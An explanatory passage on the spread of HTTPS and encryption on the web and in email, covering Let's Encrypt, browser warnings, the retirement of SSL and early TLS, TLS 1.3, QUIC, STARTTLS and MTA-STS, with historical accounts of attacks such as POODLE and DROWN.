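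Let's Encrypt grew quickly, issuing 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019. By then it accounted for more valid certificates than all other authorities combined. It had 13 full-time staff that May and expected to spend about $3.3 million that year. The certificate and domain totals overstate the number of protected sites. A measurement cited by Tiefenau and colleagues found that only half of the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate presented a valid one to visitors.

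### Pressure from browsers

Browser makers could influence site owners whom no mandate covered. They began by reserving new features for secure pages. Chrome and Firefox allowed only HTTPS sites to use service workers, which are scripts that run in the background and let a page work offline. In April 2016, Chrome stopped HTTP pages from asking for a visitor's location. Browser makers wanted to keep network attackers from abusing powerful features, but these restrictions also gave developers a reason to switch to HTTPS. Browsers also supported HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, only over encrypted connections. Google had made HTTPS a minor factor in its search rankings in August 2014.

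For two decades, browsers marked HTTPS pages with a padlock and HTTP pages with nothing, so unencrypted pages looked normal. In January 2017, Chrome began to label HTTP pages "Not secure" if they asked for a password or credit card number, and Firefox introduced a similar warning. Chrome extended the label in October 2017 to HTTP pages where a visitor typed anything, and in July 2018 to all HTTP pages, so a shop that had avoided HTTPS to save money now had a warning beside its name.

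Google proceeded in stages because people learn to ignore warnings they see constantly. Felt, who worked on Chrome, and colleagues recommended checking how often a proposed warning would appear in each country and on each operating system before introducing it.

### How adoption grew

Measuring how much of the web uses HTTPS is surprisingly difficult. Felt and colleagues, from Google, Mozilla and Cisco, illustrate the problem with two people who search for cats and read the same nine results. Alice opens each result in a new tab. She loads Google once over HTTPS and nine sites over HTTP, so 10% of her page loads are secure. Bob uses one window and goes back to Google after each result, so 50% of his page loads are secure.

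The researchers therefore combined several measures of HTTPS adoption, all of which rose. Chrome and Firefox counted page loads on users' machines and sent back totals without browsing histories, and Chrome also recorded how long each page stayed in view. The researchers scanned lists of websites to see which supported HTTPS and which redirected every visitor to it. They also examined traffic on a Japanese network.

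| Measure | Earlier share | Share in early 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 popular non-Google sites, HTTPS available | 39% (February 2016) | 54% |
| The same sites, HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% |
| About a million sites, HTTPS available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% |
| The same million sites, HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% |
| Web traffic on one Japanese network link | About 20% (January 2014) | About 40% |

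In the United States, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, or 77% counting navigation within a page, such as moving between Facebook profiles. In South Korea the figures were 29% and 44%. Felt and colleagues predicted that desktop browsing would be largely HTTPS within two years but that, without some breakthrough, small sites would need five more years.

According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), the share of Chrome page loads over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the platform, to 95–99% around 2020, and has hardly changed since. Most of the remaining loads are visits to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. For public sites alone, the 2025 share was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, and over 99% on Android and Mac.

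Even a few per cent is dangerous, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted request to send a visitor to a malicious page. Users don't notice many of these requests, because the site redirects the browser to HTTPS before any label can appear. In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS, starting with Chrome 154 a year later.

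On 21 October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the planned warning was on by default for all users. They explain that the old label often went unnoticed and appeared only after the browser had exposed the visitor's data. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Users who accept the risk for a site don't see the warning there again unless they go two weeks without visiting it.

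Google says Chrome is the first browser to do this by default for everyone. HTTPS is still not mandatory, since a visitor can continue to the site or turn the warnings off. But the default has reversed since 2017, when all the major browsers tried HTTP first if someone typed an unfamiliar address. Chrome now asks the visitor before using HTTP.

### Which push mattered most

The pushes overlapped, and no controlled experiment could separate their effects. Some of the growth came before most of them, including Let's Encrypt, the federal mandate and Chrome's labels. Naylor and colleagues followed about 25,000 customers of a European internet provider and found that 44.3% of their web connections used HTTPS in September 2014, more than twice the share of two years earlier. Some of this early growth followed changes at large companies that could always afford certificates. The share jumped in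 April 2013 when Facebook made HTTPS the default, and the volume of encrypted data rose sharply after YouTube started to encrypt videos in January 2014.

Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among popular sites in the following years to public demand, which the Snowden disclosures had strengthened, and to the features that required HTTPS. For small sites, they credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which could switch many customers at once. These are informed judgements rather than tested findings. The researchers also had an interest in the answer, since most of them worked for browser makers and Richard Barnes had also helped to build Let's Encrypt.

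The decisions of a few large companies probably did most to protect people's browsing, while free automated certificates did most to increase the number of protected sites. By 2019 more than a third of the million most popular sites used Let's Encrypt, but it ranked only fourth among certificate authorities by the number of connections from a sample of Firefox users. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), a study from Google and the University of California San Diego, found that most page visits were secure because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS.

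The case for the mandate is weaker. Bucknall and colleagues list it with Let's Encrypt and browser warnings as one of three changes that finally made HTTPS widespread, but there is little evidence of how far it influenced anyone beyond the federal agencies it bound. The effect of the labels is also hard to isolate, because adoption was already rising steeply when Chrome introduced them. None of these measures guaranteed adoption. South Korean site owners had access to the same free certificates and their users to the same browsers, yet in early 2017 the country's share of secure page loads was less than half that of the United States.

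The order also mattered. Large sites first switched to HTTPS and certificates became free, which made HTTP unusual enough for browser makers to treat it as a fault. If browsers had shown a prominent warning on most of the web in 2010, people would have learned to ignore it, and small sites would have been penalized for not buying an expensive certificate.

### Who bears the costs

The spread of HTTPS increased the power of gatekeepers, companies that can impose requirements on others because so many depend on their software or services. Google had no authority over other people's websites, but it decided what Chrome users saw when they visited one. As the magazine Increment describes, browser and operating system makers also sometimes expel a certificate authority for breaking their rules. Its certificates then become useless to the sites that bought them.

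Let's Encrypt depended on the same companies, because a new authority has to wait for browser makers to accept its key and for users to install the updates. Buying an established authority's key would have cost between $1 million and $8 million. Instead, Let's Encrypt persuaded IdenTrust, an existing authority, to vouch for it in October 2014. By August 2018, all the major browser and system makers had accepted Let's Encrypt's own key. As an American organisation, it must also follow US sanctions, so it refuses some people and organisations and limits its service to some governments. As Let's Encrypt succeeded, websites came to depend on it. If it stopped issuing certificates for three months, every site that relied on it would need a new supplier.

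Any trusted authority can also issue a certificate for almost any site, so each authority is a possible point of failure. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created false certificates for Google and other companies, and attackers used one to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. *Mission Accomplished?* (Amann, Gasser and colleagues, 2017) describes the protections that followed such compromises, including Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they never requested. Automation has not solved fraud either. A criminal who registers a name that resembles a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, because the check only establishes that the applicant controls the name.

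Small sites have to maintain an ACME client or pay a host that does. The owners of some old sites have no plans to update them, and visitors now see a warning even if the pages contain only a family history. Neglect also explains some of the remaining HTTP traffic from companies. When Google contacted those responsible for the largest number of insecure page loads, it found that many had given no attention to switching to HTTPS, though the change was not especially hard for them.

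Certificates that browsers trust are hard to get for equipment on local networks. Millions of home routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can establish who owns it. Google exempted such addresses from the new warning, reasoning that an attacker would have to be on the same network.

People with slow or expensive connections lost the shared caches that had stored popular pages nearby. In December 2014, participants on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list argued about whether a village with poor access would prefer caching to encryption. Mark Nottingham reported that people who had worked with such communities found that many valued security and privacy more. Bowman (2014) replied that reliability was what really mattered to their businesses.

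## Retiring old encryption and building protocols with no insecure mode

Many sites that adopted HTTPS kept accepting old versions of its encryption that researchers had already broken. That encryption, first called SSL and later TLS, went through six versions between 1995 and 2018, and a browser and a server agree on one each time they connect. When a better version comes out, the earlier ones stay in use until someone turns them off. The IETF can deprecate a version, which means formally stating that nobody should use it any more. MCP's maintainers have since done the same with one method of client registration. Support for a deprecated feature may be removed years after it is deprecated, or may already have been removed by then.

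### How long removal took

The table shows when four old encryption technologies were retired. The last column gives the year the main browsers turned each one off by default. RC4 is a cipher, an algorithm for encrypting data, that both SSL and TLS could use.

| Version or cipher | Serious weakness known | IETF prohibition | Dropped by major browsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2 (1995) | 1995 | March 2011 | 2006 |
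| RC4 (1987) | 2001 | February 2015 | 2016 |
| SSL 3 (1996) | 2014 | June 2015 | 2014–15 |
| TLS 1.0 (1999) and 1.1 (2006) | 2011, for TLS 1.0 | March 2021 | 2020 (Internet Explorer 2022) |

*DROWN*, by Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, reports that researchers broke SSL 2 almost as soon as Netscape published it. The protocol's handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides choose a cipher, had no protection. An attacker in the middle could therefore trick a browser into picking a weaker cipher than it normally would. *Prohibiting Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) Version 2.0*, by Turner and Polk (2011), lists this as one of four deficiencies in SSL 2.

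Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2 turned SSL 2 off in 2006. Microsoft's *Upcoming HTTPS Improvements in Internet Explorer 7 Beta 2* reported that only "a handful of sites" still required it. Mozilla developers had a list of 102 such sites and wanted most of them fixed first. One developer also worried that novice users couldn't tell from the error message whether the site or the browser was at fault. The IETF didn't ban SSL 2 until five years later, although the TLS 1.1 specification had warned in 2006 that a remnant of it would be phased out "with all due haste".

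RC4 lasted longest after its weaknesses became known. In *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015), the IETF acknowledged that servers often preferred RC4. One reason was that many administrators had switched to it after BEAST, a 2011 attack on the other main type of cipher in TLS 1.0. A 2013 attack on RC4 could recover a secret that a browser sent repeatedly, but it needed about 67 million sessions (2²⁶). Popov judged such attacks close to practical.

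Browser makers announced together in September 2015 that they would drop RC4 in early 2016. Threatpost's *Google, Mozilla, Microsoft to Sever RC4 Support in Early 2016* gave 26 January as the planned date for Firefox. Microsoft (2016) set a date in April, then postponed it after customers objected, even though it described RC4 as breakable "within hours or days".

SSL 3 was retired fastest because the POODLE attack of 2014 had no reasonable workaround and few people still needed the old version. It carried about 0.3% of Firefox's HTTPS connections, though TechSpot noted that this still meant millions of transactions a day. Firefox 34 turned it off that December, as SecurityWeek's *Mozilla Fixes Vulnerabilities, Disables SSL 3.0 in Firefox 34* reported, and Chrome followed in January. Mozilla's *The POODLE Attack and the End of SSL 3.0* (2014) acknowledged that websites with many visitors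 on Internet Explorer 6 could not yet disable it.

Barnes, Thomson and colleagues explain in *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (2015) that TLS had fixed several of SSL 3's flaws with extensions, which are optional fields in the handshake. SSL 3 does not support extensions, so it could not be fixed in the same way.

Removing TLS 1.0 and 1.1 was harder to justify, because developers had found ways to blunt the known attacks. Moriarty and Farrell (2021) argued in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* that as software libraries dropped the old versions, only outdated copies would still contain them, and newly discovered flaws in those copies might go unfixed. Both versions also relied on an ageing hash function, SHA-1, to detect changes to the handshake. An attacker could force a downgrade with 2⁷⁷ operations, well below the modern safety margin.

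To retire TLS 1.0 and 1.1, Moriarty and Farrell had to update 84 earlier RFCs, including the core OAuth specification and the IETF's own 2003 guidelines on writing about security. Some of these RFCs had named TLS 1.0 or 1.1 as the minimum version, and others had recommended TLS 1.0 because it would work with the most programs. The IETF had already advised that programs SHOULD NOT use either version, and the new document changed this to MUST NOT.

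In every case except RC4, the main browsers acted before the IETF did. The IETF's prohibitions were still useful to software maintainers. Moriarty and Farrell describe deprecation as "additional justification" for developers who want to stop supporting an old version, since a developer who deletes working code has to explain the decision to customers who relied on it.

### How an old version endangers users of the new one

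Suppose the person in the café has an up-to-date browser, the library has an up-to-date server, and both still support SSL 3 so that they can work with older equipment. Normally they would never use SSL 3 with each other, because the browser offers its highest version, the server picks the highest that both support, and each side then checks that nobody altered the exchange.

Some faulty servers, however, broke off the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't know. To reach them, browser makers programmed their browsers to retry with successively older versions. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) calls this the "downgrade dance". An attacker who controls the café's router can block every attempt that offers TLS. The browser then responds as if the server were old and falls back to SSL 3.

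The attacker can then exploit a weakness in SSL 3, which encrypts data in blocks of fixed size. The sender fills the last block with padding, and the receiver does not properly check the padding's contents. A script on another page makes the browser send the library's server one request after another, each with the visitor's login cookie. In each request, the attacker replaces the padding block with a copy of the block that holds part of the cookie. The server usually rejects the altered request, but it accepts about one in 256, which lets the attacker calculate one byte of the cookie. A 20-character cookie takes about 5,120 requests (20 × 256). With the whole cookie, the attacker can take over the account, as Firesheep's users did.

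Turning off SSL 3 at either end stops the attack. For sites that couldn't do so, Möller and colleagues recommended that browsers add a signal whenever they retry with an older version. A server that receives the signal and supports a newer version refuses the connection. Before disabling SSL 3 altogether, Google removed the retry to SSL 3 from Chrome 39 in November 2014, according to SC Magazine's *Chrome 40 promoted to stable channel includes 62 security fixes*.

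Microsoft observed that a fallback to TLS 1.0 with RC4 was usually caused by an innocent error but looked exactly like an attack, so browser makers couldn't detect attacks just by watching for suspicious retries.

While POODLE required a browser that supported SSL 3, the DROWN attack, which researchers disclosed in March 2016, required only a server that supported SSL 2, even if no browser ever used it. In a common way of setting up a TLS connection, the browser encrypts a secret with the server's public key. An attacker records several hundred of these connections and sends altered copies of the encrypted secrets to any server that accepts SSL 2 and holds the same private key. The server's replies leak enough information to decrypt one of the recorded connections, even if that connection used TLS 1.2.

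The second server was often an old mail server belonging to the same organisation. Administrators had left SSL 2 on because, as Aviram and colleagues put it, the common wisdom was that "SSLv2 is better than plaintext". That was true for the mail connection alone, but the mail server shared its key with the website, so leaving SSL 2 on for email also undermined the website's stronger encryption.

The general form of the attack took about 40,000 connections to the old server and $440 of rented computing to decrypt one in 900 recorded connections. The attack was this cheap because SSL 2 still contained the 40-bit export ciphers that the IETF had refused to endorse at Danvers. A software bug on many servers cut the calculation to under a minute. About a third of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable in March 2016, and visitors could do nothing to protect themselves. *DROWN* concluded that SSL 2 was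 "not only weak, but actively harmful" to TLS as a whole. By 2019, after administrators had updated their servers, the vulnerable share had fallen to 1.2%.

### Two postponed deadlines

The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for businesses that handle card payments, had more power over shops than the IETF did. In April 2015 it announced that SSL and TLS 1.0 would no longer count as protection for card data after 30 June 2016. That December it moved the date to 30 June 2018. Gray reports in *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) that the council had heard from associations of retailers and restaurants, among others.

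The council still required new systems to support TLS 1.1 or later immediately, and payment processors to offer it to their customers by the original date. A shop that still used the old versions needed a written plan for replacing them. Card terminals could keep using the old versions indefinitely if someone could verify that the known attacks didn't work on them. This exception is defensible because POODLE depends on a script running in a browser, and card terminals don't browse the web.

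Jeremy King, the council's international director, told eWeek that the delay was possible because "we're not seeing criminals accessing cardholder data through these vulnerabilities". This is reasonable evidence about the most common ways of stealing card numbers, but weaker evidence about eavesdropping, which leaves few traces on the victim's systems.

In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would all disable TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in the first half of 2020. By acting together, they avoided the risk that users would switch browsers when a site failed in one of them. Google's *Modernizing Transport Security* (2018) reported that 0.5% of Chrome's HTTPS connections used the old versions. The card industry's deadline, which had passed three and a half months earlier, may have contributed to this low figure, but TLS 1.2 was also ten years old by then.

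Firefox 74 disabled the old encryption protocols TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on 10 March 2020, just as the COVID-19 pandemic was closing offices and schools. Mozilla turned them back on on 23 March because, according to its *Firefox Release Notes*, some government sites with critical information about the virus still depended on them. Mozilla had expected to inconvenience visitors to neglected sites, but the pandemic had made some of those sites important. It disabled the protocols again on 30 June, in Firefox 78.

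Users could still override the block with a button that re-enabled the old versions for every site. Mozilla's *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020) described the button as a temporary measure while site owners upgraded. A reader, Tim Fisher, commented that people in a hurry would click it without reading and lose the protection for good.

Microsoft moved its date for the new Edge browser to July 2020. For Internet Explorer, which many companies kept for old internal software, it first chose September 2020 and later moved the date to 20 September 2022, almost four years after the joint announcement. Microsoft's *Plan for change* (2020) stated, "We are not deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 support", and organisations could still turn the old versions back on after these dates.

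### HTTP/2: optional on paper

Designers of a new protocol can leave out the insecure option, so that nobody has to spend a decade removing it. The IETF's HTTP working group had this chance with HTTP/2. The design grew out of SPDY, a Google protocol that ran over TLS, and the group was developing it when the Snowden disclosures began. In November 2013 the group's chair, Mark Nottingham, proposed that HTTP/2 work only for HTTPS addresses on the open web.

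The group couldn't agree, because certificates still cost money and were unavailable to devices on home networks, and operators of caches and filters relied on reading traffic. Some participants also feared that a strict rule would keep people on the old version of HTTP, without the new version's speed or encryption. RFC 7540, which the IETF published in May 2015, therefore defines HTTP/2 both with and without TLS, but requires TLS 1.2 or later when a connection uses TLS.

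The main browser makers imposed encryption anyway by implementing only the encrypted form. A practical reason was that many middleboxes, devices such as firewalls and proxies that inspect or alter traffic between two endpoints, were built for the old HTTP and mangled anything else. Encryption hid the new format from them. The unencrypted form is still used mainly between programs inside data centres, roughly where its defenders had said people would need it.

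### TLS 1.3 and the middleboxes

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, removed the weak options that earlier versions had accumulated. It doesn't support RC4, SHA-1 signatures in the handshake, or the block encryption that the POODLE and BEAST attacks exploited. It also removed the key exchange that the DROWN attack depended on, in which the client encrypts a secret with the server's public key. An administrator can't misconfigure TLS 1.3 to use any of these because the protocol doesn't include them.

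Deploying TLS 1.3 was harder than designing it. TLS had always included a version number so that a newer program could offer its version to an older program. Designers expected an old server to answer with the highest version it supported, but some servers closed the connection instead. Middleboxes caused further failures because their software cut off connections whose handshakes looked different from those its makers had seen. When Google turned on TLS 1.3 in Chrome 56 in early 2017, connections through some proxies made by Blue Coat failed, and Google had to turn it off again.

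The devices were at fault, but users would have blamed the browser that stopped working. Bringing back the downgrade dance would have reopened the way for attacks like POODLE. The working group instead disguised the new version as the old one:

- The browser's opening message carries the version number of TLS 1.2. The real offer is in an extension, which older servers ignore.
- The server's reply has the layout of a resumed TLS 1.2 session, in which the two sides continue from an earlier connection.
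- Both sides can send a message that had a function in TLS 1.2 and has none in TLS 1.3, because some middleboxes wait for it.

The disguise does not weaken the encryption, and it made failures rare enough for browser makers to turn TLS 1.3 on, but it left the protocol with a permanently odd design. To avoid repeating the problem, Google's engineers made Chrome put meaningless reserved values in its opening messages. A server or middlebox that rejects unfamiliar values then fails while its maker is still testing it.

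TLS 1.3 also has built-in protection against downgrades. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 receives a request for an older version, it puts a fixed marker in the random part of its reply. If an attacker has tampered with the browser's offer, the browser recognises the marker and ends the connection. Moriarty and Farrell note that this mechanism replaced the retry signal that the discoverers of POODLE had recommended.

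### QUIC: encryption as part of the transport

HTTPS traditionally runs TLS as a separate layer on top of TCP. Someone can remove the TLS layer and still have a working connection. Anyone on the path can also read and change the TCP headers, which include sequence numbers and acknowledgements. Middleboxes came to depend on these headers, which made changes to TCP very difficult to deploy.

QUIC, which Google developed from 2012 and the IETF standardised as RFC 9000 in May 2021, replaces both layers. It runs over UDP, a minimal protocol that most networks already carry. A QUIC connection opens with a TLS 1.3 handshake and uses the resulting keys to encrypt its packets, including the acknowledgements and packet numbers. QUIC has no setting for an unencrypted connection, so encryption was mandatory to use from the start. HTTP/3, the successor to HTTP/2, runs only over QUIC, so the HTTP group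 didn't face another dispute like the one in 2013 over whether to require encryption.

QUIC's designers also wanted to keep the protocol able to change. QUIC encrypts even its first packets, using keys that anyone on the network can calculate. This doesn't hide the packets from a determined observer, but it discourages middlebox makers from building devices that depend on their details.

A network operator can still block QUIC by blocking UDP. The browser then usually falls back to HTTP/2 over TCP and TLS, which is somewhat slower but still encrypted. The POODLE attack, by contrast, was possible because browsers fell back to a broken protocol.

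Network operators had used the visible TCP headers to measure delays and find faults, and QUIC took away that ability. After a long argument, the IETF gave them one optional bit in each packet, the spin bit, which flips once per round trip. An observer can time the flips to estimate the delay without learning anything about the content.

Old software can undermine even a design like this. *DROWN* showed that an attacker could impersonate a server that used Google's early version of QUIC if another server with the same key still accepted SSL 2. The attack required about 131,000 connections (2¹⁷) and a very large calculation, after which the attacker could impersonate the server indefinitely.

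### Banks, operators and the right to inspect

When TLS 1.3 removed the old key exchange, large companies also lost a capability they had used deliberately. A bank could copy its server's private key to monitoring equipment in its own data centre. The equipment recorded encrypted traffic and decrypted it when staff needed to trace a fault, investigate fraud or satisfy a regulator. In TLS 1.3, the two sides normally create fresh keys for every connection and then delete them. This provides forward secrecy, but it also means the monitoring equipment can't use the server's private key to decrypt its recordings.

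In September 2016 a representative of the American financial industry asked the TLS working group to keep the old method. The group had already spent more than two years on the design, with forward secrecy as one of its main aims. Participants replied that the request came too late and that keeping the method would weaken the protocol for everyone. In 2017 supporters of inspection returned with narrower proposals. In one, the server would reuse a single Diffie-Hellman key, instead of creating new ones as TLS 1.3 normally does, and share it with the monitoring equipment. The group discussed the idea at several meetings up to March 2018 but did not reach the consensus needed to proceed.

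The companies had a fair case. They owned the servers, could already read everything on them, and wanted to monitor traffic inside their own buildings. They could instead decrypt traffic at a proxy, or have each server export its connection keys to the monitoring system. But both options mean rebuilding large systems that worked, and the companies argued that neither could handle the volume of traffic in a big data centre.

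Opponents answered that a protocol can't detect whose data centre it is running in. A method that gives a third party the keys works equally well when the third party is a government that has ordered a company to hand them over. The IETF had declined on similar grounds to design wiretapping features in 2000, and Schiller had made a similar point about closed networks in 2002. The dispute was over whether to build inspection into TLS 1.3, which would have required every user to trust that servers were not sharing keys, or to leave it out and have the companies pay for new monitoring systems.

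The supporters took their design to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published it in late 2018 as Enterprise TLS. The IETF objected that the name would lead people to mistake the variant for TLS, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security. A public database of software vulnerabilities lists the variant's lack of forward secrecy as a flaw. The server follows the ordinary TLS 1.3 exchange but reuses a key, so an ordinary browser can connect to it without any changes. The browser could detect the reuse by comparing the server's keys across connections, but TLS 1.3 does not require this check.

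## Email: encryption that falls back to plain text

When two mail servers can't negotiate encryption, the sending server often delivers the message in plain text, and neither the writer nor the reader finds out, whereas a browser that can't negotiate encryption with an HTTPS site shows an error. The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which carries mail between servers, had no encryption when it appeared in the early 1980s. In January 1999, the IETF published Hoffman's *SMTP Service Extension for Secure SMTP over TLS*, which added TLS as an option.

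### How one server offers encryption to another

The option takes its name from a command, STARTTLS. Its current specification is RFC 3207, Hoffman's *SMTP Service Extension for Secure SMTP over Transport Layer Security* (2002). Suppose the library emails a reader a link for resetting a password:

1. The library's mail server looks up the reader's domain in the domain name system (DNS). An entry called an MX record gives the name of the server that accepts the domain's mail.
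2. The library's server connects to that server in plain text and greets it.
3. The receiving server answers with a list of the features it supports. If STARTTLS is on the list, it is offering encryption.
4. The library's server sends the STARTTLS command, the other server tells it to go ahead, and the two perform a TLS handshake.
5. Both servers discard what they learned in plain text and start again with a new greeting. The library's server then sends the message over the encrypted connection.

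If STARTTLS is not on the list, the library's server normally sends the reset link in plain text, on the assumption that the other server is old. An attacker on the path can cause this by deleting that line from the list or garbling the command that accepts the offer. If the handshake fails, Hoffman gives the sending server three choices: deliver the message anyway, try again later, or return it to the writer.

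The receiving server can't solve the problem by requiring encryption. Under RFC 3207, a server that accepts mail from the public "MUST NOT require use of the STARTTLS extension", because doing so would block mail from older servers. The specification therefore prohibited the strongest of the five steps, mandatory to use. It did require mail software to let administrators insist on TLS for selected destinations, but they have to maintain the list by hand, and few do so except for business partners.

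### What Gmail's records showed

*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), was the first report on how widely mail servers around the world used these protections. The researchers, from two American universities and Google, studied records of Gmail's connections with other servers from January 2014 to April 2015. On one day in April 2015, they also tested the mail servers of the million most popular websites.

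Over those 16 months, the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing messages rose from 52% to 80%, and of its incoming connections from 33% to 60%. Much of the growth came from a few companies. In May 2014 the outgoing share jumped from 47% to 71% within three weeks, probably because Yahoo and Outlook had turned on STARTTLS. That October it fell from 73% to 50%, reaching its lowest point on the day researchers disclosed the POODLE attack. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that administrators trying to disable SSL 3, whose encryption is weak, broke their TLS settings and left many messages unencrypted.

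Of the 792,494 domains with a working mail server, 81.8% supported STARTTLS, but only 34.2% had a trusted certificate that matched the mail server's name, and 0.6% had one that matched the domain in the email address. A match with the mail server's name is weaker proof of identity because the library's server learns that name from the DNS. An attacker who forges the DNS answer can substitute the name of a server they control and present a valid certificate for it.

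Administrators had little reason to buy better certificates, since hardly any sending servers checked them. None of the five most popular mail programs rejected invalid certificates by default, and all five sent mail in plain text if STARTTLS was unavailable. Two of them, Postfix and qmail, didn't try to encrypt outgoing mail unless an administrator configured them to.

The researchers also looked for networks that removed the offer. They sent the STARTTLS command to servers across the internet, and some servers replied with an error message that repeated the command as they had received it. In thousands of cases it came back as a row of eight Xs, so something on the way had overwritten it. Counting servers whose list of features showed similar damage, they found 41,405 affected servers in more than 190 countries. In seven countries, these servers sent more than a fifth of the mail that reached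 Gmail:

| Country | Share of mail to Gmail from affected servers, 20–27 April 2015 |
|---|---|
| Tunisia | 96% |
| Iraq | 26% |
| Papua New Guinea | 25% |
| Nepal | 24% |
| Kenya | 24% |
| Uganda | 23% |
| Lesotho | 20% |

The paper's abstract attributes the interference to "network attackers", but the paper's evidence is more ambiguous. The row of Xs matches a documented feature of Cisco firewalls, which hide the command so that they can inspect mail for malicious content. The affected networks belonged to banks, hospitals, universities, airports and governments, and their administrators may not have known that the setting exposed their mail. Whether an attacker or a firewall hid the command, an eavesdropper further along the path could read the mail.

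### Is some encryption better than none?

In December 2014, the IETF named and defended this approach in *Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014). Opportunistic security treats plain text as the baseline and adds encryption and authentication whenever both sides support them. Earlier protocols offered either full protection or no connection. When users had trouble connecting, operators often turned the protection off, so everything went in plain text.

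On this view, a mail server that encrypts without checking a certificate is an improvement on plain text, not a failure to match HTTPS. Such encryption can't stop an impostor, but it still hinders mass surveillance. Dukhovni also defends falling back to plain text when a handshake fails, because most failures come from faulty software rather than attacks, and administrators who lose mail to these failures might switch encryption off altogether. The growth in Gmail's figures supports him, because servers could adopt STARTTLS one at a time and still exchange mail with the rest.

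The argument against fallback is that it hides failures from the people who could fix them. When a website's certificate expires, visitors complain to its operators within hours, but a mail server with a broken certificate keeps receiving mail. People sending email can't ask for a message to travel only over encrypted connections or find out afterwards whether it did. Durumeric and colleagues describe how this traps providers, who can't refuse plain text until nearly every server supports TLS and can't check certificates until nearly every server has a valid one.

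Dukhovni expected that the baseline might rise from plain text to encryption once almost everyone supported it. In *They Will See Johnny's Message*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) show that several large providers have not raised it. The researchers set up a mail server that offered STARTTLS but accepted only post-quantum key exchange, a newer method designed to withstand future quantum computers, and sent it messages from accounts at eight providers. Migadu and Namecheap completed the handshake, but the other six couldn't. Google and Proton held the message back rather than send it in plain text during the day the test lasted. Mailgun delivered it in plain text after two more attempts, and Yahoo, Outlook and Zoho did so within a second.

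A server that requested stronger encryption received mail with no encryption. The experiment covers eight providers and one unusual cause of failure, so it can't show how often real mail falls back to plain text. But Postfix and Exim, which run on 94% of mail servers in one survey, did the same when Park and colleagues built them without support for the new method.

### Letting a domain refuse plain text

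Two later standards let the recipient's domain announce in advance that it supports TLS, so a sending server that isn't offered TLS can recognise this as a fault or an attack.

Dukhovni and Hardaker (2015) adapted DANE for mail in *SMTP Security via Opportunistic DANE TLS*. DANE puts the announcement in the DNS, where the domain's mail provider publishes a record that identifies the server's key. A sending server that finds the record must use TLS and check that the key matches. DNSSEC, which signs DNS answers, stops an attacker from forging the record or pretending that it doesn't exist. DANE doesn't need certificate authorities, which suits mail servers because nobody is there to judge a warning about an unfamiliar authority. But DANE doesn't work for a domain without DNSSEC, and only about 4% of domains have it.

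MTA-STS does not need DNSSEC and works much like HSTS on the web. *SMTP MTA Strict Transport Security (MTA-STS)* (Margolis, Risher and colleagues, 2018) has the domain publish a short DNS record and a policy file on an HTTPS website. The file lists the domain's mail servers, states how long senders should remember the policy, up to a year, and sets one of three modes. In "enforce" mode, a sending server must not deliver to a server that lacks TLS or a valid certificate. In "testing" mode, it may deliver anyway and report the problem. The "none" mode lets a domain withdraw its policy. As with HSTS, first contact is the weak point, because an attacker who blocks the initial lookup makes the domain appear to have no policy.

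Few domains have adopted either standard. *MTA-STS adoption*, a survey by the monitoring company URIports, found MTA-STS policies at 0.7% of the million most popular domains in early 2026, up from 0.3% two years earlier. URIports' *MTA-STS Survey Update 2025* (2025) found that 54% of valid policies were in enforce mode in April 2025, while 45% were still in testing mode, which doesn't block any mail. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study of DANE, which found that fewer than 1% of the .com, .net and .org domains that receive mail had published the necessary records.

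Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung (2025), in *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email*, found mistakes in 29.6% of about 68,000 domains with MTA-STS, mostly in the website that serves the policy file. About 3% of the faulty domains would lose mail from senders that obeyed the policy. Of 117 mail administrators they surveyed, nearly 95% had heard of MTA-STS. Those who hadn't deployed it mainly blamed its complexity or preferred DANE.

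Of the sending domains, 19.6% checked the policies. These counts probably understate how much mail is protected, since Google and Microsoft both enforce MTA-STS on the mail they send. Microsoft's *Enhancing mail flow with MTA-STS* confirms that its Exchange Online service does not deliver mail if TLS or a valid certificate is missing.

### Forged senders

Encryption doesn't establish who wrote a message. SMTP lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, so a criminal can email the library's readers about unpaid fines in the library's name. Three additions to email address this:

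- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list in the DNS of the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature on each message, which the receiving server checks with a key from the DNS.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) links both checks to the "From" address that the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to deliver failing messages as usual ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

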